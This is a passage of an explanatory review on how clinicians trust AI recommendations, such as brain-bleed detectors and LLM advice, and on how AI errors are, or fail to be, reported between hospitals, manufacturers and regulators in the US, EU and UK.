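In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 59 nurses and nine physicians each read 21 short fictional cases online. Each case came with a diagnosis and recommendation from a large language model, and the researchers had made 11 of the recommendations wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation and rated their trust in it from 1 to 7 before learning whether it was right.

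They accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748), although they trusted these about 0.8 points less on average than the right ones. They rejected about one in six of the right recommendations (112 of 680, counting 26 that they did not answer in time).

The first four recommendations were right and the fifth was wrong. In one of the two sets of cases, average trust dropped from 5.38 to 3.56 at the fifth. Participants gave this rating before they learned that the recommendation was wrong, so many of them must have found it implausible.

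The effect of the feedback should show up in the later cases, but the results there conflict. Trust fell by about 1.1 points over the whole series in one set, after adjustment for whether each recommendation was right, but did not fall in the other. The reason for the difference is unclear because the two sets used different cases and only the set without a decline had a 45-second time limit. Even the decline in the first set is hard to attribute to the errors, because no group saw only right recommendations.

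Seeing errors does not seem to have made participants better at spotting the next one. In the published counts, they accepted the first wrong recommendation 28 times out of 68 (41%) and later ones 346 times out of 680 (51%), though the later errors may have been more convincing. Participants had not stopped relying on the AI either, since 53 of the 68 accepted a correct recommendation at case 17. The AI was wrong more than half the time, far worse than any tool a hospital would knowingly use, so these rates are weak evidence about live practice, but a team could evidently see many errors and still accept the next one.

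Reviews of the wider literature report larger effects on trust. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviews 140 studies and cites two in which trust collapsed after people saw an AI make mistakes, even though it was performing about as well as expected. However, of the 57 studies that measured trust, 41 used questionnaires or similar self-reports and only 17 observed behaviour. This matters because participants' ratings did not match their decisions in the vignette study.

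In *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, Mertz, Toskovich and colleagues (2025) found five articles on trust after an AI error, with conflicting results. Two reported that trust in AI is harder to repair because patients think people can learn from their mistakes in a way that AI cannot. Another found no difference in how readily people forgave a failure by an AI and by a human adviser. A fourth reported that bad experiences with earlier technology can put physicians off new AI tools. If so, an error by one product can damage the reputation of another that has never made it.

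### Hearing about a tool from others

When a large network shares a tool, most clinicians will see few of its errors themselves, so other people's opinions of it matter. In eight of the studies Mertz and colleagues reviewed, physicians were more likely to trust an AI system if professionals in their own field had validated it.

*Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* (Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar dependence on the institution in interviews with 22 physicians, nurses, pharmacists and other professionals. A senior oncology nurse said she would trust a tool if the hospital told her it was verified and safe, because "I cannot independently evaluate an algorithm." A senior cardiologist wanted proof, beyond an endorsement, that the tool "works safely in our patients and in our hospital."

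The nurse's position is reasonable, but it makes her trust only as reliable as the hospital's information. If a network's head office approves a tool after testing it at one site, staff at every other site may trust it because of a test that did not include their patients. The cardiologist's demand protects better against this. Some interviewees had never used clinical AI and were describing how they expected to react.

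There is less evidence on how news of an error spreads. Researchers could test this directly by telling clinicians at one hospital about an error at another, then comparing how they and an uninformed group treat the tool's next recommendations, but such studies are hard to find. Endorsements probably reach more clinicians, since a hospital announces them to everybody, while news of an error may depend on one doctor mentioning it to another.

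### Who loses trust when an AI exposes a mistake

Clinicians may also be reluctant to tell others about an error that makes a person look bad. Two experiments on this used members of the public rather than clinical teams. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people played a student planning courses with a human adviser. In half the conditions, the adviser overlooked an invalid course. Some of these advisers later found the mistake in a rule book, and an AI assistant pointed it out to others. Everyone ended up with a valid schedule.

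People who had seen a mistake trusted the adviser less and were less willing to use the adviser again. They did not trust the AI significantly more for having caught it.

Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) then ran a medical version of the experiment. They asked 166 people to watch a video of a technician scanning a leg for a blood clot and to imagine being the patient. In half the conditions, the technician made two mistakes and corrected them with help from a reference book or an AI. When they combined the data from the two experiments, mistakes again lowered trust in the human expert but had no significant effect on trust in the AI or in the expert and AI as a team. They did not test whether the drop was significantly larger for the human than for the AI.

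In the medical version, participants rated the technician's expertise higher when an AI monitored the whole scan automatically (5.7 out of 7) than when there was no AI (4.6). Routine AI monitoring may therefore harm a professional's reputation less than the experiments' other results suggest.

If clinicians reacted the same way, a radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI caught might lose some of the emergency doctor's trust, and would have a reason not to mention the miss. This is speculative, because clinicians know that colleagues make mistakes. The AI in both experiments was also always right, so the experiments cannot show who loses trust when the AI makes the error and a clinician catches it.

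### Errors that nobody hears about

Suppose both the AI and the remote radiologist had missed the small bleed in the earlier head CT example. The woman goes home, gets worse, and two days later has another scan at a larger hospital, which shows the bleed. The doctors there know that someone missed it, but they cannot see that the AI failed to flag the first scan. The radiologist could have seen this, but nobody tells her about the second scan. The emergency doctor has finished his run of night shifts. None of them recognises the AI error, although together they have the information needed to do so.

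Even before AI, an error that one team found in teleradiology might not reach another team. *Teleradiology Risks Elevated*, published by CRICO, the malpractice insurer for Harvard's hospitals, discusses claims in which a second radiologist reread a scan after a teleradiologist had issued a final report. By then the emergency doctor had sent the patient home, had probably gone off shift, and might not have known that anyone would reread the scan. A new finding might therefore not reach anyone who would act on it.

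Even within one hospital, corrections can arrive late. *Clinical impact of diagnostic imaging discrepancy by radiology trainees* examined emergency patients whose scans a trainee had read differently from the final report. It found few clinically important differences, but most of the patients concerned had left the hospital before anyone told them.

Teleradiologists typically lack earlier scans and clinical data, according to *The Accuracy of On-Call CT Reporting in Teleradiology Networks*, and they are also badly placed to learn from outcomes. In *Social networks and expertise development for Australian breast radiologists*, breast radiologists described biopsy results as the way they find out whether they were right. A teleradiologist who reports a head CT for a distant hospital may never get equivalent feedback.

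People who don't learn the correct answers may not notice that an adviser is bad, even when it is very bad. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments in which people discussed questions with an AI model. Participants learned how far to rely on the model only when the researchers told them the correct answers. Otherwise, a model that had been wrong every time was as persuasive as one that had always been right. The participants were not clinicians, and a radiologist can at least check an AI's flag against the image, but she cannot check a bleed that neither she nor the AI noticed.

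Some remote services do give their readers feedback. *Telemedicine-based system for quality management and peer review in radiology* (Morozov, Guseva and colleagues, 2018) describes a programme in Moscow in which radiologists remotely reviewed 23,199 CT and magnetic resonance images and found clinically significant discrepancies in 6% of cases. This shows that feedback can be given between sites on a large scale. However, the radiologist learns what another reader thought of the image, not what happened to the patient.

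Feedback can also contain too little detail to learn from. In *Teleradiologist Overcalls and Hedging*, an opinion column in Diagnostic Imaging, a teleradiologist recalls that a quality committee ruled he had missed a lesion in a patient's neck. The committee didn't send him a marked image or any evidence that a lesion was later found. He says that such criticism teaches radiologists to hedge.

That is one person's complaint, and few studies, if any, appear to have tested whether teleradiologists rely on an AI tool more appropriately after receiving patient outcomes. The case for outcome feedback in teleradiology therefore rests on evidence from other specialties and from experiments with non-clinicians.

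### How much one reported error proves

When a team does hear of an error elsewhere, the news may be very weak evidence about how the tool performs at their own hospital. Suppose a tool misses either 10% or 25% of bleeds at a team's hospital, and the team considers the two rates equally likely. They can judge a piece of news by asking how much more probable it would be if the tool missed 25% than if it missed 10%. The figures below are invented and assume that misses are independent.

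| What the team hears | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The AI missed one bleed picked at random | Favours the 25% rate by 2.5 to 1 |
| The AI missed at least one of 100 bleeds | Almost nothing |
| The AI missed 20 of 100 bleeds | Favours the 25% rate by about 42 to 1 |
| The AI missed 15 of 100 bleeds | Favours the 10% rate by about 6 to 1 |

Most news that clinicians pass on is of the second kind, because they mention a case when the AI missed it rather than picking one at random and reporting what the AI did. Among 100 bleeds, even the better tool would almost certainly miss at least one, so the team should expect to hear about a miss with either tool. The story becomes evidence when the team also knows the total number of bleeds, which can even reverse the conclusion. Fifteen missed bleeds sound alarming, but 15 out of 100 points to the better of the two rates.

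A single error can still matter if it reveals a cause. If a software update has stopped the tool from receiving scans, one example may be enough to justify warning every site.

### Whether the tool would fail in the same way elsewhere

Even a reliable error rate from one hospital may not apply at the next. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Machine and Deep Learning Methods in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* pooled 51 studies of AI tools for brain bleeds and found a sensitivity of 94.5% and a specificity of 95.3%. When two hospitals each checked a commercial tool on their own patients, one tool fell short on sensitivity and the other on specificity.

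*Real-World Performance Evaluation of a Commercial Deep Learning Model for Intracranial Hemorrhage*, by Chavoshi, Mansuri and colleagues at Emory University, evaluated an unnamed product on 48,208 head CTs, of which 3,136 showed a bleed. It compared the product's sensitivity and specificity with the figures in its clearance, the US regulator's permission to sell it. Sensitivity was 81.5%, compared with 93.6% in the clearance, so the product missed almost three times as large a share of bleeds as the clearance figure implied. Specificity was better, at 97.4% compared with 92.3%. The researchers used another AI model to extract the diagnoses from radiologists' reports, which will have introduced some errors, though probably not enough to explain the gap in sensitivity.

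At a hospital in Esbjerg, Denmark, the main problem was false alarms. *Real-World Integration of an Automated Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (Antulov, Kusk and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of RAPID ICH on 844 emergency scans from 2021. Two senior neuroradiologists decided which scans showed a bleed. The tool found 55 of the 63 bleeds but raised 203 false alarms. A first-year radiology resident who read the same scans found 60 and raised 72 false alarms.

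Antulov and colleagues also list results for RAPID ICH from its clearances and from four earlier studies:

| Source of the figures | Version | Scans with a bleed | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US clearance | 1.0 | – | 89.9% | 94.3% |
| Earlier study | 1.0 | 52% | 95.6% | 95.3% |
| Earlier study, suspected strokes | 1.0 | 12.1% | 91.9% | 84.4% |
| Esbjerg | 1.0 | 7.5% | 87.3% | 74.0% |
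| US clearance | 3.0 | – | 96.8% | 100% |
| Earlier study | 3.0 | 52% | 97.8% | 99.5% |
| Earlier study | 3.0 | 10.7% | 96.2% | 99.5% |

The lower sensitivity in Esbjerg could be due to chance, since the sample had only 63 bleeds, but the lower specificity could not. The same version of the same product wrongly flagged about 5% of scans without a bleed in one study and 26% in Esbjerg. A warning from Esbjerg about false alarms would have been accurate there but badly misleading at the other site.

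### Why one product errs differently

Differences in patients probably explain much of the gap between Emory's result and the clearance figure. The Emory tool found 95.9% of bleeds larger than 10 mm but only 75.2% of small ones. At those rates, its sensitivity would be about 92% in a hospital where four-fifths of bleeds were large and about 79% in one where four-fifths were small. That difference is about as large as the gap, without any change to the software. The tool also found 86.8% of new bleeds but only 66.8% of old ones.

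Age matters too. In Esbjerg, the most common causes of false alarms were thickening of the membrane around the brain (71 scans) and harmless calcifications (58). These calcifications become more common with age, and half of the patients were over 67. The same concern applies outside imaging. An infectious disease specialist in the Jordanian interviews pointed out that an AI trained on American prescribing data might recommend the wrong antibiotics, because resistance patterns differ in Jordan.

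**Scanners and settings** may also matter, but the Danish study cannot show how much because all its scans came from one scanner, as 5 mm slices. A thick slice can blur a tiny bleed into the tissue around it, so a hospital that sends the AI thinner slices might see fewer misses.

**Prevalence** affects the share of flags that are right, as the VA calculation showed, so two sites can have the same share for different reasons. Only 21.3% of flags were right in Esbjerg and 21.1% at the VA. The VA's share was low mainly because bleeds were rare. In Esbjerg bleeds were almost three times as common, but the tool was much less specific. If 20% of patients had a bleed, about 70% of the VA detector's flags would be right, compared with 46% of the Esbjerg tool's. A radiologist told only that about four in five flags were false could not tell whether the main cause was rare bleeds or a less specific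 tool.

The **threshold** for flagging a scan may also differ. If a vendor or hospital raises it, the tool misses more bleeds but gives fewer false alarms. Emory's results fit this pattern, but a different mix of patients could also have produced them.

A warning about an AI tool can go out of date when the **software version** changes. The results Antulov and colleagues published in 2026 describe how version 1.0 of RAPID ICH performed in 2021. The tool did much better in the studies of version 3.0, although these took place at other sites, and Antulov's team could not run both versions on the same scans. A hospital that now uses version 3.0 can't assume it will see as many false alarms.

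Some errors also follow from a product's known limits. RAPID ICH identifies suspected bleeds as small as 0.4 ml, and seven of the eight bleeds it missed in Esbjerg measured no more than about 6 mm. A round bleed of that size has a volume of about 0.1 ml. Other hospitals should expect the same misses, and could have predicted them from the product's specifications.

### What a useful error message contains

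Whether a hospital sends it informally or through a formal reporting system, a message about an AI error should let the recipients judge whether it applies to them. That requires:

- the product, its version and its threshold, if the sender knows it;
- what the AI showed, when it appeared and who saw it, since a late flag and a missing flag are different problems;
- the correct diagnosis and how the sender knows it, for instance from surgery, a repeat scan or a second reader's opinion;
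- the type and size of the abnormality, with relevant details such as the patient's age, earlier surgery or movement during the scan;
- the scanner and slice thickness;
- how many similar cases the sender has checked, and how many of them the AI got wrong;
- what the clinicians did, so that recipients can tell an error that someone caught from one that reached the patient.

"The AI missed a bleed last night" contains almost none of this. An invented message that does might read:

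"Version 1.0 of our bleed detector did not flag a 5 mm bleed in an 81-year-old woman, and the radiologist also missed it. A repeat scan two days later showed it clearly. We use 5 mm slices and the vendor's standard threshold. The detector has missed 9 of our last 60 bleeds, including 8 of the 20 that were under 6 mm."

The recipients now know that the problem is small bleeds and can look for it in their own records. Suppose they find 30 bleeds under 6 mm and their detector flagged all of them. Its true miss rate for such bleeds could still be as high as about 10%, but is very unlikely to be near the sender's 40%. They should be a little cautious, because their records include only the bleeds that somebody eventually found.

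## How are AI errors reported between organisations?

In the United States, no single system collects reports of AI errors from everyone who might notice them. Hospitals record their own incidents, state agencies and confidential safety bodies collect reports from many hospitals, and manufacturers report some problems to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. Some errors go unreported at every step, and those that a clinician accepted are probably among the most likely to be missed. Most of the evidence concerns patient harm or medical devices in general, so applying it to AI in distributed teams requires some inference.

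Suppose that the earlier head CT case, in which both the AI and the remote radiologist missed the bleed, happened in the US. The small hospital, the teleradiology company and the larger hospital that later found the bleed could report the error through several channels:

| Channel | Who must report | Who may report |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital incident system | Staff, under the hospital's own rules | Any member of staff |
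| State reporting system | Hospitals, for the events that state law lists | Varies by state |
| Patient safety organization | Nobody | Hospitals and other providers |
| Manufacturer | Hospitals and similar facilities, for deaths and serious injuries | Anyone |
| FDA | Manufacturers, for deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions; hospitals, for deaths | Clinicians and patients |
| ECRI, a safety nonprofit | Nobody | Providers and clinicians |

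None of these channels obliges one provider to tell another that its AI was wrong.

### Inside the hospital

The doctors who found the bleed would probably start with their own incident system, if they reported it at all. Hospitals fail to record many harmful events, whatever the cause. The inspector general's office at the US Department of Health and Human Services identified harm among Medicare patients discharged in October 2018, then asked the hospitals whether they had recorded it. According to its report, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, half of the events never entered an incident reporting or other surveillance system.

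Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports on a survey of 266 harm events. Hospitals had not captured 49% of them, and HHS OIG could not tell whether they had captured another 16%. Staff did not consider the event to be harm in 46% of the missed cases, and in 18% it was not standard practice to record such events. Hospitals investigated only a few of the events they captured.

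An AI error is even harder to record, because the person reporting it has to know that AI was involved. Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026) describes how Duke Health, which manages more than 100 algorithms, is adding a flag to its incident system so that staff can mark incidents that AI may have contributed to. Reviewers who understand AI then help investigate. Raj Ratwani of MedStar Health, which has a similar mechanism, called this approach "a weak solution" because staff may blame something else for a problem the AI caused.

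In the head CT case, the doctors who found the bleed never saw the AI's output, so they would have had no reason to use such a flag. The flag would help only if someone sent the case back to the teleradiology company.

Even people responsible for safety are often unsure whether they have encountered an AI error. In 2026 ECRI, which investigates problems with medical technology, surveyed 124 people, most of them leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. Thirty-one per cent had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% did not know. Nine per cent, or about 11 people, reported an AI error that had reached a patient or affected a decision about care.

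These percentages count respondents rather than errors, so someone who saw one wrong output counts the same as someone who saw a hundred. The tools respondents encountered most often were ambient scribes (37%), which draft notes from a recorded consultation rather than read images. The survey is therefore weak evidence of how often diagnostic AI goes wrong. The large "unsure" group is more informative, because an organisation cannot report an error that its own safety staff cannot identify.

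### State systems

Hospitals report few harm events to outside bodies, even after staff record them. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* examined 94 events that hospitals in the same study had captured. State law or the federal agency that runs Medicare required hospitals to report 15 of these, but they reported only five. They also voluntarily reported seven of the other 79. Hospitals are known to have reported 12 of the study's 266 harm events to an outside body, or fewer than one in 20.

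Pennsylvania law requires hospitals to report near misses as well as harm, and the state's Patient Safety Authority collects the reports in a database. The Authority's staff examined a limited sample of reports that involved AI for *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events* (2025). In most of them, AI had detected a problem or helped to prevent one. Many reports described an AI tool detecting a significant finding on an image that a human had missed. Others involved software that predicted when a patient was about to get out of bed, although staff often could not reach the patient in time to prevent a fall.

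Very few reports described AI as a cause. In some of these, the AI had misread an image. Another problem was that a new AI program for a monitoring device produced so many notifications that staff were slow to notice an urgent one. The Patient Safety Authority gave no counts, so the exact proportion is unknown.

It gave several reasons why its database may undercount AI errors. A search can miss a report that mentions neither AI nor the product's name. Staff may not know that a device uses AI, or may not realise that its design contributed to the event. If a clinician follows a poor recommendation, the mistake may go unnoticed until much later.

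The last reason could produce much of the imbalance by itself. When an AI catches a human misread, its result disagrees with the radiologist's report, so someone has to investigate and knows from the start that the AI was involved. When a radiologist accepts a wrong AI result, there is no disagreement to investigate. If the bleed is found later, the incident looks like an ordinary missed diagnosis. We therefore cannot tell from the Pennsylvania reports whether AI prevents more errors than it causes.

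The same newsletter includes a story, unrelated to AI, about a fault that affected a whole hospital. On a Sunday night a nurse noticed that her pager was not receiving heart-monitor alarms. She sent test pages to her colleagues, and none of their pagers worked either. No other unit had noticed the failure, and engineers restored the alarms within a few hours. One report was enough because anybody could confirm the fault by sending a test page. A hospital that hears of one missed bleed has no similarly quick way to test its own detector.

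### Confidential reports to safety organizations

A patient safety organization (PSO) is a body that the US government has certified to collect and analyse safety reports from healthcare providers. Reporting is voluntary. Federal law keeps the material confidential and, with limited exceptions, prevents lawyers from obtaining it for a lawsuit. That protection should matter to radiologists who fear that an AI flag could become evidence against them.

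The Joint Commission, which accredits many US hospitals, issued guidance on AI in 2025, written with the Coalition for Health AI. The guidance recommends that hospitals voluntarily report AI safety events, without identifying details, to bodies such as patient safety organisations (PSOs).

PSOs have had trouble turning such reports into national warnings, according to HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025). In a 2023 survey, 44 PSOs said they worked with hospitals, and the typical one served 47 hospitals. Only 23 of the 44 used a version of the standard reporting format, and in 2022 only three sent data to the national database meant to combine PSOs' reports. The database received about 200,000 reports that year, while one PSO told investigators that it collected 500,000 a year.

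Some hospitals do not trust the legal protection, partly because state courts have interpreted it differently. Others fear that federal agencies will punish them for events they share. Hospitals also complain that they have to describe the same event in different ways for different bodies.

Even a complete database might not help much with a specific AI tool. Experts told HHS OIG that the database's published analyses mostly show broad trends, such as the types of event. A hospital cannot learn from such trends whether its version of a detector misses small bleeds. In a distributed team, the small hospital and the teleradiology company might also belong to different PSOs, so neither PSO would have all the information about a case.

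### From the manufacturer to the FDA

US device rules require manufacturers to report any death or serious injury to which their product may have contributed, and any malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. Manufacturers usually have 30 days to report, or five days if the problem needs urgent action to protect the public. Hospitals, nursing homes and outpatient diagnostic centres must report deaths and serious injuries, but not malfunctions. Reporting is voluntary for individual clinicians.

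The woman with the missed bleed got worse, so her injury may well count as serious. But the hospital where she was first treated does not run the AI, and the hospital that found the bleed has no connection with it. The teleradiology company does run it, but a company whose radiologists read from home may not belong to any category of facility that must report. The manufacturer clearly must report, but only once it learns of the event.

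The FDA publishes the reports it receives in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) searched it for reports on 823 AI devices and found 943 from 2010 to 2023. A product that identifies microbes in laboratory samples and a blood glucose monitor for consumers together accounted for 594 of them (63%).

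Imaging triage software, the FDA category for tools that alert clinicians to a suspected emergency such as a brain bleed, had two reports in total. *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?*, a blog post by the consultancy Hardian Health, claims that the 83 products in this category have never had any. The bleed detector at Emory University missed about 580 bleeds in a single evaluation. Radiologists presumably caught most of those, so few would have required a report, but even two reports for a whole category of software can hardly include every serious miss.

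Many of the reports that do arrive lack basic facts, and those on AI devices lack more than most:

| Missing from the report | AI devices | Medical devices overall |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

Reports that omit the location are a particular problem for a tool that many sites share, because an analyst cannot tell whether ten reports describe one hospital with an old scanner or ten hospitals with the same fault.

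*From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) summarises an earlier analysis of 266 MAUDE reports on machine-learning devices. Of these reports, 16% described actual harm, 9% disruption to care and 4% near misses. Manufacturers had submitted 241 of them, and hospitals and similar facilities only 11. Most of the reports concerned a single model of mammography machine, often because of mechanical faults such as parts that moved unexpectedly. Only 25 involved an error by the algorithm itself.

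That analysis also separated faults in the device from problems in how people used it. Use problems made up only 7% of the reports, but 56% of them involved harm, compared with 13% of device problems. This could mean that use problems are more dangerous, or that people seldom report them unless someone gets hurt, while manufacturers report device faults routinely.

### Why the counts give no error rate

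The number of reports about a tool depends on how often clinicians use it, how often it goes wrong, and what share of its errors somebody notices and reports. MAUDE records only the final result. Two invented tools show how misleading that can be:

| In one year | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Scans read | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Harmful errors | 1,000 | 500 |
| Error rate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200 |
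| Share of errors reported | 2% | 1% |
| Reports | 20 | 5 |

Tool A has four times as many error reports as tool B but a fifth of its error rate. If both manufacturers published the number of scans, dividing reports by scans would still make A look only 2.5 times as safe as B, instead of five times, because A's users and manufacturer report a larger share of errors.

Real differences in reporting could be much larger. Hardian Health notes that the maker of RayStation, which is used to plan radiotherapy, reported minor issues more than 90 times, none of which led to a recall. Babic and colleagues also suggest that some products may have many reports because their manufacturers are conscientious. A product with few reports can still have a dangerous fault. WAVE, a remote patient monitoring platform, had only two reports, but both described a failure to send emergency alerts to the right people.

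*AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* lists several reasons why clinicians do not report errors: they may not connect the event with a device, may not know how to report it, or may work in a culture where people do not report. Hardian Health suspects that nearly every radiologist has seen an AI make a mistake and that hardly any have told the FDA, whose online form it calls clunky. This is the impression of a consultancy that sells regulatory services, but the small number of reports is consistent with it.

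### An accepted error is not a malfunction

The FDA's form works best for a machine that breaks. A scanner that stops mid-examination has plainly malfunctioned, and the hospital can say when it happened. But a bleed detector that misses a bleed may be performing as the manufacturer said it would. Even the figures in the Emory detector's clearance implied that it would miss six or seven bleeds in every 100.

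Babic and colleagues give a similar example. If software puts a patient's chance of a disease at 80% and the patient turns out to be healthy, that case alone can't show whether the software was wrong, because one in five such patients should be healthy. If only 30 of 100 patients given the same 80% have the disease, the estimates are clearly too high, but a report about any one of those patients would not show it. At Emory, too, the shortfall appeared only when researchers counted the results for thousands of bleeds.

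The rules mention user error as a possible factor in a reportable event, so a radiologist's over-reliance on AI could qualify if it contributed to a serious injury. But it is much simpler to record that she missed a bleed. To report over-reliance, someone would have to suspect that she would have found the bleed without the AI, and there is seldom a record of her first judgement to support that suspicion.

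Under-reliance is even less likely to produce a report. Babic and colleagues imagine a triage tool that works so badly that doctors ignore it. They have no particular reason to tell the manufacturer, and poor usefulness is not normally reportable. A radiologist also has little reason to report a false alarm that she dismisses in a minute, because it injures nobody. If the habit of dismissing flags later leads her to dismiss a flag for a real bleed, that case too will probably look like a human miss.

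A wrong result that someone accepted can still reach MAUDE if the manufacturer investigates. In January 2019 a patient had a negative result from HeartFlow, a service that uses AI to estimate blood flow in the arteries of the heart. The patient later developed serious chest pain, and another scan showed that the result was a false negative. HeartFlow traced the error to one of its human analysts and filed the event as an injury. Babic and colleagues treat this as a misclassification because the software had not failed. For a hospital using the service, however, the result is equally wrong whether a person or the software produced it.

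### Recalls and hazard notices

Hospitals learn of faults mainly through recalls and safety notices. The FDA uses the word "recall" both when a manufacturer takes a product off the market and when it corrects a problem, for instance with a software update. Recalls range from Class I, where there is a reasonable chance of serious harm or death, to Class III, where harm is unlikely.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them (4.8%), typically about 15 months after authorisation. The recall rate was 12.1% for products that combined software with hardware and 2.1% for standalone software, such as most image readers.

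These recall rates are calculated per product, so they don't measure how often a tool gives a wrong reading. One recall can affect every hospital that uses a tool, and a tool can give many wrong readings without being recalled. Standalone software may have fewer recalls because it has no parts to break, or because its failures are harder to notice.

Public reports also seem to give little warning of recalls. Only 14 of the 43 recalled devices had a matching report in MAUDE. Another seven appeared in European safety notices but not in MAUDE, and 22 appeared in neither. Ren and colleagues matched reports by product and manufacturer name, so they may have missed some. Even so, a hospital that monitored MAUDE for early signs of trouble would probably have found nothing about most of these devices.

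In Ren and colleagues' data, manufacturers had recalled 12 of the 31 devices with reports of problems in how people used them, compared with 31 of the 872 others. After adjustment, such reports were associated with about three times the risk of recall, but the uncertainty ranged from no increase to more than ten times the risk. Ren and colleagues conclude that problems of use most often triggered recalls, but the data do not establish that misuse led to the 12 recalls, because the same devices often had software or output problems too.

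In teleradiology, a recall notice may also not reach the doctors who need it. A manufacturer normally writes to its customer, which in this case is the company that reads the scans. The emergency doctor who acts on the reports works for a different organisation. Unless the company passes the notice on, the doctor may never learn that the detector used for last month's reports had a known fault.

ECRI's Problem Reporting Network avoids some of these gaps. It has taken free, confidential reports about medical technology since 1972. In August 2026 ECRI added a route for suspected AI errors, including wrong outputs caught before they reached a patient. ECRI's clinicians and engineers investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. If they identify a risk, ECRI sends manufacturers, providers and regulators hazard reports with advice.

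This route would suit the missed bleed better than the FDA's form because the sender does not have to show that anything malfunctioned. The personal reply also gives clinicians a reason to report. But the network is voluntary, and an investigator would still need the AI's output from the teleradiology company to work out what happened. ECRI has not published results from the new route, so it is unclear whether clinicians will use it. It remains separate from ECRI's PSO, which has gathered more than eight million safety reports of all kinds.

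### Duties in the EU and the UK

Manufacturers in the EU and the UK must report serious incidents with their devices to the national regulator. British clinicians may report problems through the regulator's Yellow Card scheme, while clinicians' reporting duties in the EU vary by country. As in the US, the law therefore relies heavily on manufacturers, who can report an error only after they hear about it.

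Field safety notices give European hospitals information that MAUDE does not provide. EU law requires a manufacturer to issue a notice when it takes corrective action, and national regulators publish them online. A notice describes what the manufacturer is doing about a problem, which is more useful to another hospital than an unconfirmed complaint. Ren and colleagues searched the websites of 18 countries, including the UK, and found 179 distinct notices about 39 of the 903 AI devices they studied.

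The right notice can be hard to find. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Kale and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 databases around the world and found that most do not mark which devices use AI. A product may also have different names in different countries. The UK keeps its safety alerts separate from its register of devices, and the public register does not give device names.

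The EU plans to collect its member countries' incident reports in EUDAMED, its central database for medical devices. When Ong and colleagues published their review in February 2026, EUDAMED's incident-reporting section was not yet running, and each country still kept its own records. A Danish hospital with a faulty detector and a German hospital with the same product might therefore have to search two national systems, in two languages, to find that they share a problem.

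The EU also requires manufacturers to produce periodic safety reports, and Hardian Health would like the US to do the same. Babic and colleagues propose quarterly updates to the FDA, in which manufacturers would describe changes to the training data, where hospitals use the tool and how well it performs there. Regular reports could reveal a pattern that no single incident form would show, such as a detector that misses twice as many bleeds at one group of hospitals as at another. To calculate miss rates, the manufacturer would need the patients' final diagnoses, but in a distributed service the hospital that knows the diagnosis may have no contact with the company that runs the AI.

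## What happens to patients when AI advice is followed or rejected?

Following wrong AI advice or rejecting correct advice can injure a patient, but usually only if several other things also go wrong. Few studies follow patients far enough to detect such injuries. Most of those few found better decisions or faster treatment, but no clear evidence that patients ended up healthier. The most useful studies come from Kenyan primary care clinics, emergency imaging and stroke networks.

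### From an AI output to an injury

In the earlier head CT example, the patient could come to harm whether the radiologist followed a wrong AI result or rejected a right one:

| Link | Wrong output followed | Correct output rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Output | The AI misses the bleed | The AI flags the bleed |
| Response | The radiologist trusts the clear result | The radiologist dismisses the flag as a calcification |
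| Action | The emergency doctor sends the woman home on blood thinners | The same |
| Failure to catch it | Nobody rereads the scan or calls her back | The same |
| Injury | The bleed grows | The same |

The two chains are identical from the third link on. A false alarm can also start a chain, for instance if it leads the emergency doctor to stop a drug that was preventing a stroke.

Most wrong AI advice does not injure the patient. In a hypothetical example, an AI gives wrong advice about 800 of 10,000 patients. Clinicians accept it for 400 of them, and it changes the care of 200. Colleagues or follow-up visits catch 140 of those errors in time, and six of the other 60 patients are injured. A trial of this size would have almost no chance of detecting six injuries among all the patients who get worse for other reasons.

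Accuracy studies measure whether the AI's advice is correct, and most reliance experiments measure how clinicians respond to it, but not what then happens to patients. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a review of 4,609 clinical studies of large language models, of which 1,048 used real patient data, and only 19 of those were prospective randomised trials. Injury reports record harm to patients but seldom establish how the clinician responded to the AI.

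### Two studies in a Kenyan clinic network

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, a practitioner with about three years of training who often has no senior colleague to consult. Penda's AI Consult sends the officer's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o during the visit and displays a green, yellow or red signal. The officer can ignore a yellow signal but must acknowledge a red one before continuing. Officers at many sites share the tool but not patients, and the patients attend in person, so the results apply only partly to telemedicine.

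*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 Penda clinics. Half the clinicians at each clinic, chosen at random, had access to an AI decision support tool. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 of the visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool.

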